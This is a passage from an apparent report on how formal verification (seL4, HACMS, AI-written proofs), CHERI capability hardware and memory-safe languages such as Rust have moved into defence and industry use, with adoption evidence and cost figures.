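The tests also don't show how much of the improvement came from formal proof. The original quadcopter used unencrypted communications, so ordinary encryption would have stopped some of the first attacks. The Linux partition test gives better evidence for seL4 because only the kernel's isolation separated the attackers from the rest of the computer. But nobody ran the same test on a good unverified kernel for comparison.

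### From HACMS to the MQ-9

The managers wanted military agencies to require proofs of correctness in their calls for bids, so that companies would acquire the skills to win the contracts and then reuse those skills in civilian products such as pacemakers. During the last phase, researchers studied how to apply the tools to ground robots, ship controls, weapons and satellites. Every study produced a report, and some also led to a trial on part of the system. Fisher notes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that Congress, in the defence act named after John McCain, told the Pentagon to study the methods. Neither the studies nor the act obliged contractors to use them.

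DARPA kept funding research. Its Cyber Assured Systems Engineering program (CASE) developed tools for designing systems that resist attack. PROVERS, which is still running, aims to make proof tools usable by ordinary engineers, because existing ones are slow and difficult. BAE Systems won a $6 million contract under PROVERS (BAE Systems, 2024).

Another PROVERS team, led by Collins Aerospace, ran part of the company's mission software for groups of drones on seL4 without changing the software. The rest did not run on seL4 because the software needs several processor cores, and seL4's support for them was unfinished. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, reports that the software completed a surveillance mission in simulation. Collins was at roughly the stage where Boeing's engineers had started on the Little Bird about a decade earlier, though with a newer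 product.

By 2025 Fisher was running DARPA's software office, and she said much of the defence industry was "choosing to leave the doors open" (Breaking Defense's *DARPA aims to make defense firms 'much, much harder' to hack* (2025)). That June DARPA announced two schemes to spread the tools. In the Capstone program, DARPA and the armed services share the cost of trials on working military systems. Each trial lasts about two years and should measure cost, time and the expertise required, as well as security. The Accelerator pays toolmakers to work with defence contractors on smaller, 18-month projects. A red team attacks the system before and after, according to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Accelerator*, so these projects could give much better evidence of what the tools add.

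The first Capstone system is the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone made by General Atomics. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) says that testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months. The Air Force hopes to shorten this by checking code as engineers write it. It chose the MQ-9 partly because the technical and cultural barriers were low. That is sensible for a first trial, but a good result may not carry over to programs where those barriers are higher. The schedule is two years, so results should arrive around mid-2027.

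The Senate Armed Services Committee has ordered the Pentagon to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods into production. In his slides, *Provable Security*, Shull (2026) claims over 20 successful transitions so far, DARPA's word for getting research results to users, but does not list them. He attributes a "transition gap" to several causes, including a shortage of experts, a lack of policy that rewards adoption, and a misconception that the methods cost too much and take too long. It seems early to call this a misconception, because the seL4 proof was expensive and the Capstone trials that are supposed to measure current costs have not finished.

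Shull proposes a ladder of five levels, so that a program can start cheaply. The lowest requires only an automatically produced description of a system's architecture, the middle one a certificate of memory safety, and the highest a proof of security against a stated kind of attacker. Each level has a concrete deliverable that an official could write into a contract, which would help with the problem Watson and colleagues identified for memory safety, that buyers lack words for what they want. But more than ten years after HACMS delivered its first attack-resistant drone, Shull was still asking his audience how the government should describe such requirements and how it would know whether the work had succeeded.

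### seL4 in NIO's cars

One of the clearest commercial uses of seL4 is at the Chinese carmaker NIO. Two or three people began experimenting with it there in 2021, and the project later grew to about 40 people, according to *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (Qu, 2024), a talk at seL4's annual conference. The result, SkyOS-M, went into mass production in September 2024 in the L60, a car from NIO's ONVO brand. SkyOS-M runs body-control functions, and NIO hopes to extend it to other parts of the car.

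SkyOS includes the seL4-based SkyOS-M, a Linux-like system for complex tasks, an Android version for the dashboard and a very small system for simple controllers. According to Qu's slides, over 600,000 NIO vehicles had at least one SkyOS system by October 2024. That number far overstates the reach of seL4, because it includes earlier models that had shipped since 2022 with other SkyOS systems, and SkyOS-M had been in mass production for only about a month.

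NIO's engineers also had to write much of an operating system on top of seL4, including services for files, networks and devices. The kernel's proof does not cover those services. Qu mentions a shortage of developers with microkernel experience, which resembles the Pentagon's complaint about experts.

Other companies sell seL4 in smaller markets. The seL4 Foundation lists a voice system for air traffic controllers and an operating system for critical connected devices, and says that many other users cannot be named publicly. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) confirms that security- and safety-critical systems use it and discusses the practical obstacles. On the scale from the first section, seL4 has shipped in products but is not usual practice in any large field. HACMS gave it publicity and a very demanding test. How much this influenced NIO is unclear, since Qu credits seL4's verification and its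 record in safety-critical systems.

### Verification at Amazon and Facebook

Large internet companies adopted formal methods for their own reasons. Engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, found that testing missed subtle design errors in systems that run on many computers at once. At Amazon's scale, a one-in-a-million event happens every second. The engineers turned to model checking, in which a program explores every state that a simplified design can reach. The engineer who introduced it avoided the phrase "formal methods" and called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code", which helped his colleagues keep an open mind. Fisher and colleagues cite Amazon's experience as a reason the time was right for HACMS, not as a result of the program.

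Facebook's Infer was even more convenient. It checks a proposed change to the company's apps in under ten minutes, and the programmer must fix the errors it finds before submitting the change. It could process millions of lines of code, but in 2017 it proved only the absence of two kinds of error, crashes from null pointers and failures to release resources.

Both companies own the systems that fail, and both chose methods that fit into their engineers' daily work. A contractor that builds a drone for the Air Force has less reason to invest, since the customer bears most of the harm from an attack. Amazon has remained interested, and Leo de Moura, who created the proof checker Lean, is now a vice president at Amazon Web Services (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*).

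### Proofs written by AI

AI is unusually well suited to writing proofs because a small checking program rejects any step that does not follow, so nobody has to trust the model or read the proof. Until recently the models were too weak for this to matter much. The best published result was from GPT-4, which proved 27% of a sample of seL4's theorems. In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) reported that a small model trained on seL4 proofs could prove 52% of 660 theorems. Humans still had to choose the theorems and supply the surrounding definitions.

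By the autumn, AI agents were doing whole projects. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system from MIT with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework. They spent under $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus the cost of cloud computers. If the two of them did all the human work full-time, the project took a little under 0.6 person-years. Per line of code, that is roughly one-fifteenth of the labour that the seL4 proof took. The saving is larger if we include the nine person-years that seL4's team spent on tools.

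The comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different things. The xv6 proof covers parts of the system that seL4's relies on without proving, such as the start-up code and devices that write directly to memory. But unlike seL4's, it does not show that one program cannot leak another's secrets. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are among the world's leading experts and had helped to verify the FSCQ file system ten years earlier. They sent the agents 6,058 prompts, which together contained about three times as much text as their paper. AI has made experts far more productive, but this project does not show that a team without experts could do the same.

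The xv6 proof overturns one lesson from HACMS. Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code because writing a program and its proof together is much easier. Although xv6 was not designed for verification, the agents and their supervisors completed the proof after finding and fixing 11 bugs in the code.

Anthropic then applied verification to existing code on a much larger scale. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working on the compiled code, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Anthropic sells Claude, but a proof checker gives the same verdict no matter who wrote the proof.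 The company's commercial interest matters more in its choice of properties and libraries. Security properties are also a narrower goal than the functional correctness proved for seL4.

Smaller teams are attempting similar work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a five-week project in which Hickey directed agents on consumer subscriptions in work ranging from a verified compiler to the design of a processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program on the x86 processors found in most PCs. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues listed a reliable mathematical model of x86 among the field's unsolved and labour-intensive problems.

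*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving all of seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals with one existing agent would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in fees. At $200,000 per specialist per year, the original 11 person-years would cost $2.2 million, so the saving would be modest. The paper multiplied the number of goals by an average price from other problems, and used the estimate to motivate a cheaper method. The xv6 project's bill was hundreds of times smaller, partly because subscriptions cost much less than paying for each request. I expect prices to keep falling, but a budget for a large program should allow for a wide range of costs.

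Now that proofs are easier to produce, Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck is writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. The software that checks the proofs also needs some scrutiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the proof checker Lean, mentions a bug in Lean's logic and recommends extra tests before anyone relies on AI-written proofs.

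A bad specification is harder to catch because the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. For example, if the specification of the visitor program requires only that no name can change `is_admin`, a program that sets `is_admin` to 1 for everyone at the start would satisfy it, and an AI agent could supply the proof.

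## How does CHERI work, and has it reached the market?

CHERI is a processor design in which the hardware checks every use of memory, so it can protect old C code that nobody has rewritten or proved correct. Unlike formal verification, it doesn't need a written description of what a program should do. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International started the project in 2010 with DARPA funding, and the British government later paid for a full-size prototype. The prototype worked, but CHERI made programs a few percent slower. Companies have been slow to adopt it. In 2026 most users were still running trials, and the first commercial chips were small ones for embedded devices, the computers inside products such as cameras and industrial controllers.

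### Pointers that carry their own limits

A pointer is the address of something in memory. On an ordinary processor it is just a number, so a faulty program can add too much to it and reach other data. CHERI, short for Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions, replaces these pointers with capabilities. A capability is a kind of key that a program needs to use a piece of memory, similar to those in seL4. In CHERI, the pointer itself is the key, and the processor checks it.

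A capability is twice as long as an ordinary pointer, so it takes up 128 bits on a 64-bit processor (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, *CHERI*, 2024). It also has one hidden bit, the tag. The table shows the parts of a capability for the visitor record from the first section, assuming the record starts at address 1000.

| Part | What it does | Value for the visitor record |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Gives the place of the next access | 1000 to begin with |
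| Bounds | Limit the range of addresses | 1000 to 1011 |
| Permissions | Limit the kinds of access | Read and write, but not run as code |
| Tag | Marks the capability as genuine | 1 |

Before each access, the processor checks that the tag is 1, that the permissions cover the action and that the address lies within the bounds. If a check fails, the processor blocks the access, and the operating system normally stops the program. The checks are fast because the processor can do them while it works out the address, without looking anything up in a table.

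Storing both bounds in full would have made pointers four times as long. CHERI compresses the bounds by storing them relative to the address and rounding them for large objects. Memory allocators therefore have to leave padding around large objects so that the rounded bounds of one don't overlap the next.

The tag stops an attacker from forging a capability. When the processor starts, it creates a few capabilities from which all others are derived. The operating system gives each program copies with tighter limits, and the program tightens them further for each object. Instructions can shrink the bounds or remove a permission, but a program that tries to widen the bounds gets a capability whose tag is 0. The hardware also clears the tag when a program writes ordinary data over a capability in memory, so an attacker who chooses all 128 visible bits still cannot set the hidden tag.

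Researchers have produced machine-checked proofs that the instruction set of Morello, the British-funded prototype, enforces key properties, including correct checks of addresses against their bounds. Like the proofs for the Orange Book's A1 class, these cover the design, so a mistake in the circuits could still violate those properties.

### The visitor program again

If someone types a forty-letter name into a CHERI version of the visitor program, the first twelve letters fill the record's twelve bytes. The thirteenth would go to address 1012, which is out of bounds, so the processor stops the program before anything outside the record changes. If an attacker found another way to overwrite the address of the next instructions, the new value would have no valid tag, so the processor would not jump to it.

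The nine-letter name is a harder case. Its ninth letter lands in `is_admin`, which is part of the same record, so a capability with the record's bounds allows the write and the visitor still becomes an administrator. To prevent this, the compiler has to give `name` its own eight-byte bounds. CHERI compilers can do that, but they don't by default because it would break the many C programs that use a pointer to one field to calculate where the whole record begins.

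At its default setting, CHERI does not stop the textbook overflow. In *Biting the CHERI bullet*, Shamal Faily (2025) of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory lists among CHERI's risks the compiler defaults that put compatibility ahead of security. Faily recommends removing these defaults, and accepts that adoption would then cost more.

When CHERI catches an attack, the program usually stops. That is much better than letting an attacker take over, but anyone who can trigger the error can still crash the program. Faily points out that this could be a safety hazard in some systems. A drone's flight software, for example, would need a way to recover in the air.

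### Old pointers to reused memory

Bounds don't prevent use-after-free bugs, because a pointer to freed memory is still genuine and stays within its bounds. Protection against these bugs is called temporal safety.

Sources disagree about whether CHERI protects against the use of outdated pointers. Faily writes that it does not and that no one plans to add this protection. Watson and colleagues report that CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI, already provides it for applications. The disagreement is mostly about whether software counts as part of CHERI. The processor does not check for outdated pointers, but software can use the tags to find them.

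When a program frees a piece of memory, CheriBSD quarantines it before reusing it. The system periodically sweeps through memory and clears the tags of any capabilities that point into the quarantine. After that, no old pointer works and the memory is safe to reuse. The sweep can find pointers reliably because the tags mark which blocks of memory hold them, whereas on an ordinary machine a pointer looks the same as any other number.

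The sweeps take time, and memory can't be used while it is in quarantine. The method also doesn't cover the stack, where programs keep short-lived data, because that memory is reused too often. Watson and colleagues regard temporal safety as perhaps CHERI's most important limitation. Alex Rebert, who works on memory safety at Google, agreed in a talk to CHERI developers. In *Memory Safety at Scale*, Rebert (2026) says that prototypes carry a "heavy tax" and that wide use may need breakthroughs in processor design.

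Small chips have less memory to sweep. Microsoft researchers designed a version of CHERI for them called CHERIoT, and *CHERIoT* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes protection against use after free that works every time. CHERI therefore protects best against this type of error in the cheapest devices.

### Compartments inside a program

Code on a CHERI processor can reach only the memory for which it holds capabilities, so engineers can limit what each part of a program can access. For example, they could give an image decoder capabilities only for the compressed picture and the memory where it writes the result. An attacker who took over the decoder with a malicious picture could ruin the result but not read passwords held elsewhere in the program. Engineers can also seal a capability so that other code can pass it on but can't change it or use it directly.

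Watson and colleagues describe CHERI's compartments as a defence against a "malicious programmer" as well as an "imperfect" one. Chrome needs a separate process for each part it isolates, which adds considerable overhead, whereas CHERI's compartments can share one process. The CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge runs its website on a Morello computer with a compartmentalised web server.

DSIT's market study noted in 2024 that compartmentalisation is less mature than CHERI's memory safety. Several of the defence teams in Faily's evaluation could not find adequate instructions for it. People at one meeting of the British programme could not agree on what the term meant. One team found that when a program crashed inside a compartment, the debugger could not show which line of code was responsible, so the engineers went back to printing messages as the program ran.

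### How much code has to change

Moving most programs to CHERI means recompiling them and fixing a few lines. In a British-funded pilot in 2021, a Cambridge spin-out company adapted about six million lines of desktop software in three staff-months, changing roughly 1,600 of them (0.026%). The core of FreeBSD needed changes to 1.4% of its lines because an operating system handles memory much more directly.

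Problems arise when a program stores a pointer in an ordinary integer, which has no room for the bounds, or assumes that pointers have a certain length. One defence team found that CMake, a common tool for building software, uses the length of a pointer to tell 32-bit computers from 64-bit ones, so it did not recognise a machine with 128-bit pointers.

Line counts make the work look easier than it is. The same team had to add or change only 49 lines in a library of 216,650, but Faily notes that finding the affected code sometimes took a long time. Similarly, CheriBSD came with about 10,000 memory-safe software packages in 2023, but some were known only to compile, while Watson and colleagues used others every day. Firefox and Chromium were not among the packages and had to run as ordinary Arm programs, without CHERI's protection.

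Recompiling is still far less work than rewriting the code in Rust. A speaker in a talk published by InfoQ said that makers of embedded systems consider recompiling everything routine, but soon turn away anyone who tells them to rewrite twenty years of C.

### Speed, chip area and memory

The lowest measured slowdown for Morello's design is 5.7%, on part of a standard set of test programs. That figure comes from an improved version of the design running on reprogrammable chips, with a workaround for a known flaw, rather than from the chip Arm manufactured. Arm and Cambridge estimate a slowdown of 1.8% to 3% for a more mature processor. Neither figure includes any slowdown from temporal safety.

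Some defence teams saw larger performance losses. One widely used networking framework at times handled 35% less traffic. The teams could not tell whether CHERI, the experimental chip or their own changes were responsible, so the results are weak evidence about CHERI itself, but they do show what a company trying out the board would have experienced.

CHERI added less than 6% to the area of Morello's processor cores and caches, but the relative increase is larger on a tiny chip. *CHERI Mocha* (Orensanz Martinez, 2026) gives figures for Ibex, a small open-source processor core. The plain core has the area of 57,000 basic logic gates, a version with conventional memory protection 81,000, and one with CHERIoT 90,000. Switching to CHERIoT would therefore enlarge the core by 11% for a manufacturer that already uses conventional protection, which seems modest, but by about 58% for one that uses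 the plain core.

Memory use also rises. The tags add less than 1%, since there is one for every 128 bits, but the longer pointers add a good deal in programs that have many of them, and quarantined memory also takes up space.

### How many flaws it would stop

Microsoft's security team reviewed the company's critical vulnerabilities from 2019 and found that CHERI with temporal safety would have reliably blocked more than two-thirds of the memory-safety flaws. If memory errors are about 70% of the flaws Microsoft fixes, CHERI would have stopped roughly half of the total. That would be a very large effect for one technology, but DSIT puts it higher, stating that CHERI "addresses up to 70%" of known common vulnerabilities.

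Faily is more sceptical, writing that CHERI by default deals with only two of the ten most dangerous types of software weakness on a widely used list. That comparison is a little harsh, because the list includes types, such as SQL injection, that are unrelated to memory and that CHERI's designers weren't trying to prevent.

DARPA also paid for an exercise in which outside hackers attacked a CHERI system. They found two vulnerabilities in the software that CHERI itself relies on. Watson and colleagues write that a real product will have to avoid these.

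CHERI helped companies find old bugs in their software, a use its designers had not expected. When companies adapted their code, they kept finding these bugs because each illegal memory access stopped the program at once. One defence team thought it worthwhile to test software on Morello even if the final product would run on ordinary chips.

### DARPA and the British programme

CHERI's first funding came from CRASH, a DARPA program that also funded rival approaches. Turner (2026), in *The next cybersecurity battleground is inside the processor*, puts the whole program at $100 million and traces CoreGuard, another security product for processors, back to it. Watson and colleagues acknowledge seven US defence contracts for CHERI, the latest from 2024. DARPA also supported the team's work with Arm, whose processor designs are used in nearly all phones. That work began in 2014, according to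 a talk by Watson (2024).

Five years later CHERI still had no industrial chip. The British government announced its Digital Security by Design programme in January 2019 to break the deadlock between chip makers and software makers. It committed £70 million, and industry was to contribute the rest of the budget. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* gives the total as £187 million.

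The largest result was Morello. Arm took the Neoverse N1, a processor core used in cloud data centres, and added CHERI to it. Arm had only about a year to design the prototype. The chip had four cores, ran at 2.5 GHz and went out on a limited number of development boards in 2022. Starting from a commercial processor was a good choice because it let engineers run complete operating systems and desktop software and compare the results with a product people already used.

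The programme then gave the boards to potential users. Its Technology Access Programme let companies try their own code on them, and seven demonstration projects covered fields such as online shopping, cars and utilities. By 2024 more than 40 companies and dozens of universities had worked with CHERI.

When the programme ended in 2025, the funding agency UK Research and Innovation summed up the results in fourteen claims in *Digital Security by Design (DSbD) programme outcomes*. The first is that recompiling for CHERI would mitigate 100% of past memory-safety vulnerabilities, but the explanation underneath gives a range of 70% to 100%, depending on the software. Another is that CHERI is "mathematically proven", which claims much more than proofs about an instruction set can show. Others have better support, such as the claim that a small university team adapted over 150 million lines of C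 and C++.

UKRI was assessing its own spending, so some optimism is to be expected. It is more telling that nearly all the claims are about what CHERI can do, and none is that customers had bought a product containing it. In the last one, UKRI concedes that established practices in safety-critical industries can be a barrier to adoption.

### A year with fifteen defence teams

Faily's evaluation is the most useful check on these claims because it records what happened when people outside the project tried to use CHERI. His laboratory received 29 proposals and paid 15 teams from companies and universities to move defence-related software to Morello over 12 months. The software included drone flight controls, a smart camera, a Python interpreter and a system for passing data between networks with different secrecy levels. Only one team had wide experience of CHERI.

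Most teams succeeded to some degree, but many had to cut back their plans. Common software they relied on, such as Python's libraries for numerical work, did not exist for CheriBSD. Instructions were out of date or scattered over several websites. Boards reset themselves, and one team's Wi-Fi became extremely slow at unpredictable times. Most of these problems come with any experimental computer and are weak evidence about whether CHERI is a good idea, but they show that the prototype was far from something a contractor could build a product on.

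Certification may be harder to fix. Aircraft software needs records of its requirements, designs and tests, which the open-source code that CHERI depends on lacks. Defence should be a promising market because it has decades-old C code that is too expensive to rewrite, but its certification rules favour technology already in use.

The evaluation is limited because Faily analysed only the teams' written reports and published no measurements of security. The teams mostly checked that their software still worked and did little to test whether it resisted attack. The tools have also improved since then. The CHERI Alliance's *Unlocking the Future*, which appears to be a reply to Faily, accepts that documentation needed work but says there is "no practical reason why using CHERI should be difficult".

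### Which industries might buy it

A 2024 study by RSM UK Consulting for DSIT counted 136 companies and an estimated 875 people actively engaged with CHERI, most of them in Britain. Government competitions had produced most of the awareness of CHERI, so these counts measure how many participants public money had attracted and are little guide to how many would have bought a chip. The people involved were mainly engineers and security staff, while senior managers and marketing departments knew much less about it.

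| Industry | Prospects, according to the study | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and tablets | Low in the near term | CHERI would compete for chip space with features that customers want, and a huge amount of software would need updating |
| Embedded devices | Best | Processors are simple and cheap, open designs exist, and many products have little old code |
| Telecoms equipment | Mixed | Fewer repairs could repay the cost, but operators replace equipment slowly |
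| Defence | Some interest | Governments can ask for CHERI when they buy, though secrecy makes it hard to share results |
| Cars | Some | A hacked car is dangerous, but supply chains and regulations are complicated |

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Arm all knew about CHERI, so more publicity would not have changed the outlook for phones. The study predicted that embedded devices would adopt CHERI first, and that has been correct so far.

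### The first commercial chips

SCI Semiconductor, a British start-up, has come closest to the market. Its founders include David Chisnall, a former Microsoft researcher who helped develop CHERI. The company's ICENI chips are microcontrollers (single-chip computers for embedded devices) that use Microsoft's CHERIoT design. Public money also helped. The CHERI Alliance's *lowRISC and SCI Semiconductor Release Sunburst Chip Repository for Secure Microcontroller Development* (2025) describes an open chip design that supports ICENI and came from a project under the British programme.

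The chips have arrived later than planned. In early 2024 SCI expected to ship from the end of that year, but by October the date had moved to 2025, according to eeNews Europe's *First CHERI RISC-V embedded chip and Early Access Programme* (2024). In November 2025 the project's blog, CHERIoT (2025), reported that the first chips were on their way back from the factory and that mass production would follow in the new year. Chisnall announced in CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) that one was running on a development board by March 2026. In November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026), in the trade magazine CIE, still described SCI as "developing" the range. Such delays are common for a company's first chip, but they mean that there is still very little evidence from paying customers.

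Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026) reports that, by SCI's own figures, the company had £7.7 million in government contracts by September, almost four times the value of its orders, which were worth over £2 million. SCI still describes "overwhelming demand" and expects the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to add to it. Two managers of a fund belonging to the state-owned British Business Bank also led its £5 million investment round. SCI says that memory errors are behind 70% of cyberattacks, but the familiar Microsoft figure this is based on measures the share of catalogued flaws, not attacks.

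OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root of trust, may matter more. A root of trust is a small chip that protects a computer's keys and checks its software at start-up. lowRISC, the non-profit company that hosts the project, says the current version, Earl Grey, is in mass production. Finney explains in *The leading Root-of-Trust now integrates CHERI security technology* that Earl Grey 2 will use the CHERIoT form of the Ibex core. Design work will continue through the first half of 2027, so products will come after that. The new chip should be about the same size as the old one because of a newer manufacturing process and other space savings.

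Buyers of Earl Grey 2 would get CHERI as part of a component they wanted anyway. SELinux reached phone owners in much the same way, as part of Android. A root of trust is also a small, self-contained system, so its makers can adapt all its software without waiting for anyone else.

| Product or project | What it is | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Morello | Arm's experimental four-core processor | Boards in use for research since 2022 |
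| ICENI | SCI's microcontroller | First chips made, orders taken |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 | Root of trust | In design until mid-2027 |
| COSMIC | Open-source security block for larger chips | Project runs to March 2028 |

*The COSMIC Project Aims to Deliver a CHERI-Powered Open Source Secure Enclave* describes the last of these. The project would put a separate CHERI processor inside a larger chip to handle keys and logins, leaving the main processor unchanged.

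### The Alliance's own assessment

The most recent survey of the field comes from an interested party. SCI is a founding member of the CHERI Alliance, which exists to promote the technology and speed up its adoption. *CHERI Adoption Programme* (Finney, 2026) discloses that DSIT pays for the study, and DSIT is part of a government that has backed CHERI since 2019.

The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) finds that adoption is growing but consists mostly of evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. Software has advanced quickly, but hardware has been slower, and most organisations still work with reprogrammable chips, development boards or early microcontroller designs. The barriers the assessment lists include too few production chips, a shortage of skills, unfinished standards and limited commercial demand. I find this account of adoption credible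 because the Alliance wants more adoption and has little reason to understate it. I am more cautious about the assessment's advice that governments should do more.

This fits the deadlock between chips and software quite well. Public money paid for Morello, a prototype chip, and engineers used it to build a lot of software, which now has few chips to run on. Finney's interim results put the lack of chips, including ones that can run Linux, first among the blockers. Morello solved the software makers' half of the problem but did not give phone or server companies a reason to manufacture a successor.

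Britain has continued to fund CHERI. The CHERI Research Centre opened in 2025 with government support, and that November UKRI announced £21 million to help bring the technology to market. The centre is helping to add CHERI to RISC-V, an open instruction set that any chip maker may use, so that the same software could run on several companies' chips. It is also working with ETSI, a European standards body, on definitions of memory safety, which could give purchasing officials the vocabulary they lack (see the first section).

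There is still little evidence of CHERI's economic value. In March 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the field to measure the returns and relentlessly reduce the cost of adoption. *CHERI* (Whitehouse, 2026) lists possible savings, such as fewer patches to write and longer-lasting products, but gives no figures. DSIT's study had called for economic case studies two years earlier. CHERI will be hard to sell to anyone but governments until manufacturers can compare the extra cost of a chip with the money saved on repairs.

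### What phone makers shipped instead

Large companies chose a different kind of hardware memory protection from CHERI. Arm introduced its Memory Tagging Extension with version 8.5 of its processor architecture. The hardware attaches a four-bit label to every 16 bytes of memory, and the program that allocates memory puts the same label into unused bits of the pointer. The processor compares the two labels on each access. Google's Pixel 8 offered this as an option for developers in 2023.

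Apple went further with Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced in September 2025 with the iPhone 17. It keeps a stricter form of memory tagging switched on for the kernel and many system programs. It also uses allocators that keep different types of data apart, and defends against attackers who try to discover the tags.

Despite the similar name, these labels work differently from CHERI's tag. A CHERI tag shows whether a pointer is genuine, and the pointer's bounds set exactly which memory it may access. A memory label only has to match, and a four-bit label has 16 possible values. If the labels are random, an attacker with a stray pointer has roughly a one in 16 chance of passing the check. A wrong guess normally crashes the program, which makes repeated attempts noticeable. Watson and colleagues wanted protection that does not depend on secrets or chance, because attackers can often steal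 a secret or keep guessing.

The visitor record's twelve bytes fit inside one 16-byte block, so memory tagging would miss the nine-letter name and any longer name up to fifteen letters. CHERI's default bounds would stop the program at a twelve-letter name, and narrower bounds would stop it at an eight-letter name, because the closing zero would no longer fit. On the other hand, memory tagging gives some protection against use after free without any sweeps, because the allocator can change a block's label when the program frees it. But memory tagging can't divide a program into compartments as capabilities can.

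Memory tagging won on phones mainly because it requires few changes. Pointers stay the same length, and most existing apps run without recompiling. CHERI lets old programs run unprotected next to new ones, but someone must first adapt the kernel, the compilers and the system libraries. DSIT's study attributed CHERI's poor prospects on phones partly to customers' lack of interest in security features. Apple's adoption of memory tagging suggests that this was only partly right, since the company gave up chip space for a feature few buyers would notice.

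Google has also relied mainly on software. Rebert recommends starting with safer languages and low-overhead bounds checks, and thinks AI translation of old code could complete the move to safer languages decades sooner. If it does, he expects CHERI to remain useful where a language can't guarantee safety, such as in operating systems and firmware, in browsers' JavaScript engines, and at the boundary between new code and the remaining C. If it doesn't, CHERI would be most useful for protecting old code that companies depend on but don't control.

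## Did official advice move developers to memory-safe languages?

Companies can adopt memory-safe languages without waiting for a new kind of processor. Between November 2022 and June 2025, US agencies and their allies published a series of papers urging developers to switch. Before the first paper appeared, Google had started moving Android to Rust, and Android's memory errors were falling. Officials asked other manufacturers to publish, by the start of 2026, their plans for switching, but CISA has not published how many did. The advice probably helped engineers who already wanted to switch, though most of the evidence is anecdotal.

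### How Rust catches a use after free

Programs written in languages like Java and Go check, as they run, which memory they no longer need. This slows them down and uses extra memory, which is one reason engineers still write operating systems and drivers in C. When the Rust compiler turns source code into a program, it determines in advance where the program can free memory.

In Rust, every piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the data when its owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the data through a reference, but they cannot use the reference after the data is gone. These four lines break that rule:

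```rust
let name = String::from("Alice");  // name owns the text
let badge = &name;                 // badge borrows it
drop(name);                        // frees the text
println!("{}", badge);             // tries to print it
```

The last line uses `badge`, so the compiler treats the text as still borrowed when the third line tries to free it. It reports an error and produces no program. If the programmer swaps the last two lines, the code compiles. A C compiler would accept equivalent code in the original order, possibly with a warning, and the program might then print whatever had replaced the text in memory.

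Rust also doesn't allow any other reference to a piece of data to be in use while one reference can change it. Suppose a program holds a reference to the first visitor in a list and then adds another visitor. If the list has run out of room, the program may move it to a larger block of memory and free the old one, leaving the reference pointing at freed memory. The Rust compiler rejects the program if it uses that reference after the addition.

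Rust usually checks array bounds while the program runs. If the visitor program stored names in an eight-byte Rust array, it would stop running when it tried to store a ninth letter. CHERI allows that letter at its default setting.

### What unsafe blocks leave open

The compiler also rejects some correct code because it cannot verify that the code is safe, and it cannot check calls to C functions. A programmer can put such code in a block marked `unsafe`. Inside the block, the programmer may use raw memory addresses, as in C, but must make sure that they are valid. Vander Stoep points out that most of Rust's other checks still apply there. Operating systems need some unsafe code to control hardware and work with older C code.

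About 4% of Android's 5 million lines of Rust, or around 200,000 lines, are in unsafe blocks. Google's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, so 200,000 lines of it would contain about 200. By November 2025 Google had found one potential vulnerability in all of Android's Rust, a buffer overflow in an image library called CrabbyAVIF, and had fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator also surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible regions, which turned the overflow into a crash that an attacker could not exploit.

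These numbers probably overstate the real difference, because researchers have had much longer to search the C code. AI tools are now searching Rust code as well. Bae (2026) reports in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* that Microsoft researchers found memory-safety bugs in Rust's own core and standard libraries. Code without any unsafe blocks could trigger some of them. Nearly every Rust program relies on these libraries, so a flaw there can matter more than one in a single application.

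Published lists of flaws are a poor way to compare the languages because Rust and C developers treat potential memory flaws differently, as Kobzol (2026) explains in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*. Rust developers generally blame a library if safe code can cause a memory error through it, even if no known program does. C developers usually blame the program that called the library. For example, the C function `strcpy` caused the overflow in the visitor program, but nobody lists `strcpy` itself as a vulnerability.

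### The official campaign

The NSA's advice began in November 2022 with *Software Memory Safety*, a short paper recommending that organisations move away from C and C++ where possible. The agency issued a new version in April 2023, according to its *U.S. and International Partners Issue Recommendations to Secure Software Products* (2023). TechRepublic's *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026* lists the languages the NSA considers suitable, which include Rust, Java, Python and Ada. The Pentagon had stopped requiring Ada in 1997.

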